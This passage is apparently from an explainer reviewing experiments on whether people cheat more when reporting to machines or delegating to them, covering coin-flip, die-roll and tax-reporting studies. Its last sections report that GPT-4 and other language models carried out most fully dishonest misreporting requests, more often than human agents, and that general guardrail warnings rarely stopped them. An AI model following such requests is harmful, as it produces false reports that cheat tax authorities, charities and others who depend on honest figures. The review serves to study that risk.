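| To a person, by Skype text chat | 55.9% | – | 11.8% |
| To an automated voice system, by Skype call | – | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| On an online form | 62.0% | 61.3% | 23.4% |

The cheating rate is the estimated share of losing flips that students reported as wins, which in this task equals the standardised report. It was about three times as high on the form as in a call. After adjusting for the students' backgrounds, the difference was about 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 9 to 23. Each method also produced nearly the same results in both years, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

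On a call, a student speaks instead of typing and reports to a person instead of a form. The other two arms test these differences separately. Students who typed their results to a person cheated about as little as those who spoke to one. Students who called the voice system heard recordings of the same experimenters asking for each result, yet they cheated about 13 points more than those who spoke to the experimenters live (95% interval roughly 3 to 22). The presence of a person therefore seems to matter more than the use of voice.

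In every condition of Cohn and colleagues' study, the experimenters knew each student's name, email address and Skype name, and promised not to ask about the results. All students knew how they would report before they flipped the coin.

Neither machine in this experiment could hold a conversation, so the results show the effect of replacing a person with a machine, but not any further effect of using a chatbot. In most online cheating experiments, participants already report on a form, so switching to a chatbot would not replace a person. Students in this experiment cheated about as much with the voice system as with the form.

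In *Man vs. Machine* (2020), Biener and Waeber had participants report the result of a private random draw, which determined their pay, to either a chatbot or a person. They also varied whether the recipient showed signs of agency, meaning the ability to act on its own. Participants were least honest with a chatbot that showed no agency and most honest with a person who did. The journal version, *Would I lie to you?* (2024), reports that signs of agency made participants more honest with a person but not with a chatbot.

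Biener and Waeber's participants were as honest on a standard online form as in a text chat with a person, but in the Zurich experiment, Cohn and colleagues' students cheated about twice as much on the form as with a person. If forms can make people as honest as human contact does, replacing a form with a chatbot might increase cheating after all. We can't tell from these two experiments whether it would. Biener and Waeber also had their first results by 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and people may treat current chatbots differently.

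### Whether people care less how they look to a machine

Cohn and colleagues think people cheat more with machines because they care less about looking honest when no person is listening. In the model by Abeler and colleagues, this would mean a lower θ, the weight a person gives to being taken for a liar. The fixed loss of utility from lying would stay the same.

If this is right, people should be especially willing to make implausible claims to a machine. If everyone reported honestly, 5.5% of students would be expected to claim at least eight wins. Among those who reported to a person, 8.4% did, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which are easier to believe, were about equally common in both groups.

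Lower guilt could produce the same pattern, though. Suppose everyone feels less guilty about lying to a machine and so claims a little more. Some students who would have claimed seven wins to a person now claim nine, and others who would have honestly reported five now claim seven, so the number claiming six or seven might hardly change.

The researchers also asked 156 online workers to imagine taking part in the experiment. The workers expected to care much less about the experimenter's opinion when reporting to the voice system, by about 1.5 standard deviations. But imagining both situations makes the contrast between them obvious, and the workers overestimated how much the voice system would change behaviour. They predicted an average of 7.3 reported wins with the voice system and 5.9 with a person, but the actual averages were about 6.0 and 5.4.

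Cohn and colleagues found little support for two other explanations, time pressure and fear of punishment. Students felt equally little time pressure with people and machines, averaging about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 6. If fear of punishment had made students cheat less with people, cautious students should have reacted more strongly to the presence of a person, but the researchers found no significant sign of this. However, they measured caution with a single general question about willingness to take risks.

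Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* that people are more willing to behave unethically towards AI and robots because they expect to feel less guilty about it. An experiment could separate guilt from concern about image by having a machine collect reports that no person will ever read and, in one arm, making another participant pay for every false claim. Harming someone should increase guilt without giving people anyone to impress.

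Some machines seem to make people more honest. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or a digital avatar than they did alone, provided it seemed aware of the situation, even when it could not intervene. A current chatbot that replies fluently may seem more aware than a recorded voice from 2014, so people might cheat less with it than Cohn and colleagues' results suggest. But signs of agency in Biener and Waeber's chatbot did not make people more honest.

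Protte and Mir Djawadi's experiment changed the task so that participants could be caught. People reported a private random draw and knew that either a person or a machine might check their report and impose a large penalty for a lie. In the arms where the rules for checking were clear, the amount of cheating did not differ significantly between human and machine checkers, but where the rules were ambiguous, people over-reported more to the machine.

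The image explanation only partly fits these results. Being caught by a person should be more embarrassing than being caught by a machine whether or not the rules are clear, so people should have cheated more with the machine in both cases. With ambiguous rules, people also told the machine fewer partial lies, tending either to be fully honest or to claim the maximum. Claiming the maximum makes sense if people see no need to look honest to a machine, but that doesn't explain the honest reports. People may have had different beliefs about how well a machine they didn't understand could detect lies.

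### Who chooses to report to a machine

Outside experiments, people can often choose between a website and a phone call. Cohn and colleagues studied who chooses which in a second experiment with 380 students. Everyone flipped a coin ten times and reported the results on an online form, claiming on average to have won 58.4% of the flips. They then flipped ten more times, wrote down the results, and chose whether to report them in a call or on a form.

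About half chose each option. For each extra win students had claimed in the first set of flips, they were 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose the form for the second. A student who had claimed ten wins was about 19 points more likely to choose it than one who had claimed five. Some of the claimed wins were real, so the link between dishonesty and choosing the form is probably stronger than these figures suggest.

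Cohn and colleagues suggest that companies could check claims more closely when customers avoid talking to a person. Many honest students chose the form too, so the choice is weak evidence about any one customer. But such choices complicate comparisons based on company records. Without random assignment, an insurer that received more false claims through a chatbot than by phone couldn't tell whether the chatbot had made customers less honest or dishonest customers had preferred the chatbot.

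### Rules, training data and a dial

The research on delegation comes mainly from Köbis and colleagues, who ran 13 experiments. In the first, 597 people in the United States saw the same ten die rolls on a screen: 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and ten 6s would have earned 60. The control group typed in their own reports. Everyone else had to let a simple computer program report for them, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of instructing it:

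- **Rules:** For each of the six possible rolls, participants stated which number the program should report.
- **Training data:** Participants chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. In one set every report matched the roll, in another every report was a 6, and in the third some reports were higher than the roll.
- **Goal:** Participants set a dial with seven positions, which ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

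People in these arms did different things, so the researchers needed a separate definition of honesty for each arm. The table gives the definitions and the approximate share of honest participants, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Arm | Who counted as honest | Who counted as a full cheater | Honest in the first experiment | Honest in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reports | People whose ten reports all matched the rolls | People who reported ten 6s | 95% (90–98%) | 95% (93–99%) |
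| Rules | People whose rules always matched the rolls | People whose rules always gave a 6 | 75% (67–81%) | 75% (67–84%) |
| Training data | People who chose the set with only true reports | People who chose the set with only 6s | 50% (43–60%) | 50% (37–58%) |
| Goal | People who chose "maximize accuracy" | People who chose "maximize profit" | 15% (8–19%) | 15% (10–25%) |

People who asked for more than the rolls were worth, but not for a 6 every time, counted as partial cheaters. On the dial, these were the people who chose one of the five middle positions.

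Köbis and colleagues had predicted less honesty with the training data and the dial because both offer plausible deniability. Someone who chooses "maximize profit" doesn't have to write "report a 6 when I roll a 1". She can tell herself, or anyone who asks, that she only set a goal and the program worked out how to reach it.

The researchers had not expected the drop from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules. Plausible deniability is a poor explanation, because a dishonest rule spells out the false report. The drop may occur because people who write rules decide once for all ten rolls, while people who report their own rolls have to lie again each time. Filling in a table of rules may also feel more like planning a strategy in a game than lying.

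The second experiment had 801 participants, and those in the delegation arms could choose whether to delegate or report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and the percentages in the table cover only them. In the dial arm, for example, that was 99 of the 200 people. If the other 101 were as honest as the control group, about 56% of the whole arm would have been honest. People who choose to delegate may also differ from people who don't, so the first experiment gives better evidence of the dial's own effect.

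### Whether setting a dial is the same as lying

A participant who sets the dial reports nothing, so the setting is not itself a misreport. It does cause misreports, though, because the program can earn more than 35 cents only by reporting false numbers. A participant who understands this and chooses "maximize profit" has knowingly arranged a lie, which seems morally close to telling one. Another participant might choose the same setting without thinking about how the program will make the extra money. Participants saw text and a looping animation explaining the interfaces, but it is impossible to tell from the setting alone whether they had thought about this.

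The middle positions are even harder to interpret. People asked to choose between accuracy and profit may pick the middle as a reasonable compromise, much as they might on a survey scale. If the seven positions were evenly spaced between 35 and 60 cents, moving the dial one step away from accuracy would add only about four cents. Partial cheating includes both that small change and personally reporting nine 6s and a 5.

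The dial also makes careless participants look dishonest. Only one of its seven positions counts as honest, so people who chose at random would be honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the share Köbis and colleagues observed. Random choices can't explain the whole result, because they would put only 14% of people at "maximize profit". According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where several of the researchers work, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated fully. That is more than a quarter of everyone who used it, so many people do seem to have wanted as much money as possible.

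In one of several checks, Köbis and colleagues relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and found similar results. The original finding therefore doesn't depend on the word "accuracy", which some people might have taken to mean how well the program worked. But the new labels are even less explicit about false reports, so this check doesn't show whether participants understood what they were asking for. Showing participants the ten numbers that the program would report at each position would make the consequences clear.

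The researchers asked a separate group what a program trained on each set of training data would do. The most common answer was correct for every set, but many people may still have misunderstood.

They also repeated the analysis using the numbers that people or programs reported instead of the three categories, and the main findings held. This makes the strict definition of honesty less of a problem, because moving the dial slightly then counts as a small amount of cheating. It doesn't solve the problem of careless answers, since people who set the dial at random would still get about half of the possible extra money on average.

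The control group may have been unusually honest too. The die appeared on a screen, so the researchers could see every lie. Köbis and colleagues note that people tend to be more honest in this version of the task. Being observed probably discourages someone who has to type a false number more than someone who only sets a dial. With private rolls, the control group might have cheated more, and the gap between the groups might have been smaller.

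Participants may also have taken the interfaces as permission to lie. Those in the control group had to think of lying themselves, but the dial and the training data presented dishonest options alongside the honest one. Participants who saw these options could reasonably have concluded that the researchers accepted any of them, as senders may in a sender–receiver game.

For these reasons, the fall in honesty from 95% to 15% is not a good measure of how much AI changes people's willingness to lie. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, two of the researchers contrast the 5% who cheated when doing the task themselves with the over 80% who cheated when they could set a vague goal. This summarizes the categories accurately, but the 5% typed false numbers, while the 80% includes everyone who moved the dial even one step from the honest end.

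### What people ask of humans and of language models

The dial experiments compared delegating to a machine with doing the task oneself. No participants used the dial to instruct a human assistant, so we can't tell from these results whether the machine mattered or only the vague way of instructing it. Köbis and colleagues came closer to answering this with language models, because people can write the same kind of instruction to a model as to a person.

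In a die-roll experiment, 390 people each wrote one instruction for a human and one for a chatbot, and also reported ten rolls themselves. About three quarters asked for honest reports, whether they were writing to the human or the chatbot. By their own account, participants did not ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more than the human (p = 0.12). Human readers and a language model also found no significant difference when they assessed the instructions without being told which agent each was for. These results don't rule out a modest difference.

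The researchers did find a difference in the tax-reporting game, where the tax went to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 people in the analysis wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a chatbot to declare 82.9%. Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points could be a lot of money for a tax authority.

That difference is based on what people later said they had wanted. When human readers and a language model judged the actual instructions, they again found no significant difference between those written for humans and those written for machines. The researchers had excluded 257 of the original 993 participants for instructions that made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the reporting task. The result may therefore not hold for people who find such tasks confusing.

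In the statement from the Max Planck Institute, Zoe Rahwan, one of the study's lead researchers, suggests that AI can lead people to request things they might not ask of other humans. The written instructions provide only weak evidence for this. Changing the agent from a human to a machine made little or no difference, while changing the instructions from rules to a dial reduced honesty by about 60 percentage points. How vague the instructions are seems to matter much more than whether the agent is a human or a machine. A manager who gives an employee a sales target without asking how she meets it is doing something similar to setting the dial to "maximize profit".

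In another of their experiments, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. They could also get a false report this way without asking for one, by choosing an agent with a record of lying. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

### How often agents carry out dishonest requests

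The clearest difference between humans and machines was in what they did with the instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and paid them for reports that matched what the writer had wanted. Human agents who refused to cheat therefore expected to earn less. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives the shares of fully dishonest requests that each kind of agent carried out in full:

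| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax reporting | 26% | 61% |

The agents did not know whether an instruction had been written for a human or a machine. The gap between human and machine agents remained when each received instructions meant for the other, so it doesn't come from differences in wording.

In the tax game, when the writer wanted to declare nothing, GPT-4 and the human agents each declared the full income 35% of the time. The humans declared part of the income in 39% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 4%. The humans may have compromised in this way because they felt uneasy about cheating a charity or were unsure what the writer wanted.

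An AI that follows dishonest instructions more often than human agents do can increase the number of false reports, even if people ask for no more cheating than before. In the die-roll experiment, about 14% of the instructions requested full cheating. For every 100 instructions, human agents would produce about six fully dishonest sets of reports, and GPT-4 would produce about 13.

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether warnings, often called guardrails, would stop four language models from cheating. Without a warning, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98%. A general reminder about fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's usual response but not that of the three newer models. The most effective warning, placed at the end of the user's message, was that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls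 under any circumstances. Such a warning is hard to use in practice because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating, and a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add it.

The researchers tested all four models in December 2024 and January 2025, and much newer models have since replaced them. Current models may differ in how often they comply with requests to cheat as much as models differed in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, so the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to any one current model.

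### Why delegation doesn't show that AI makes people lie themselves

Köbis and colleagues measured what people asked an agent to report, so their results don't show whether contact with an AI changes what people later report themselves. The people who used rules, training data or a dial were instructing programs too simple to hold a conversation. The people who wrote to a language model gave it a single instruction and got no advice.

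A fair test would compare people's own reports after using an AI with those of a baseline group. The written-instruction experiments come close, because each participant reported personally, wrote instructions for a human and wrote instructions for a chatbot, in random order. If writing to a chatbot made people less honest, those who did it before reporting personally should have cheated more in their own reports. In the tax-reporting version, Köbis and colleagues found no effect of order.

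That is mildly reassuring, but writing one instruction involves much less contact than a conversation. Participants also watched short videos before each task, including the one in which they reported for themselves, showing examples of honesty, partial cheating and full cheating. The videos could have made everyone think about cheating before the chatbot could influence them.

Delegation could still increase dishonesty if people use it often, whether or not it changes how they report for themselves. In both written-instruction experiments, 74% of participants preferred to do similar tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. But reporting ten die rolls or a single income figure takes little effort. People may be more willing to delegate a long tax return or a pile of expense claims.

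Cohn and colleagues' experiment measures people's own reports, so it is more direct evidence that machines can affect personal honesty. It shows that people cheat more when they report to a machine instead of a person. It doesn't show that the effect lasts once they are talking to a person again, or that a chatbot would make someone less honest on a form that no person would receive anyway.
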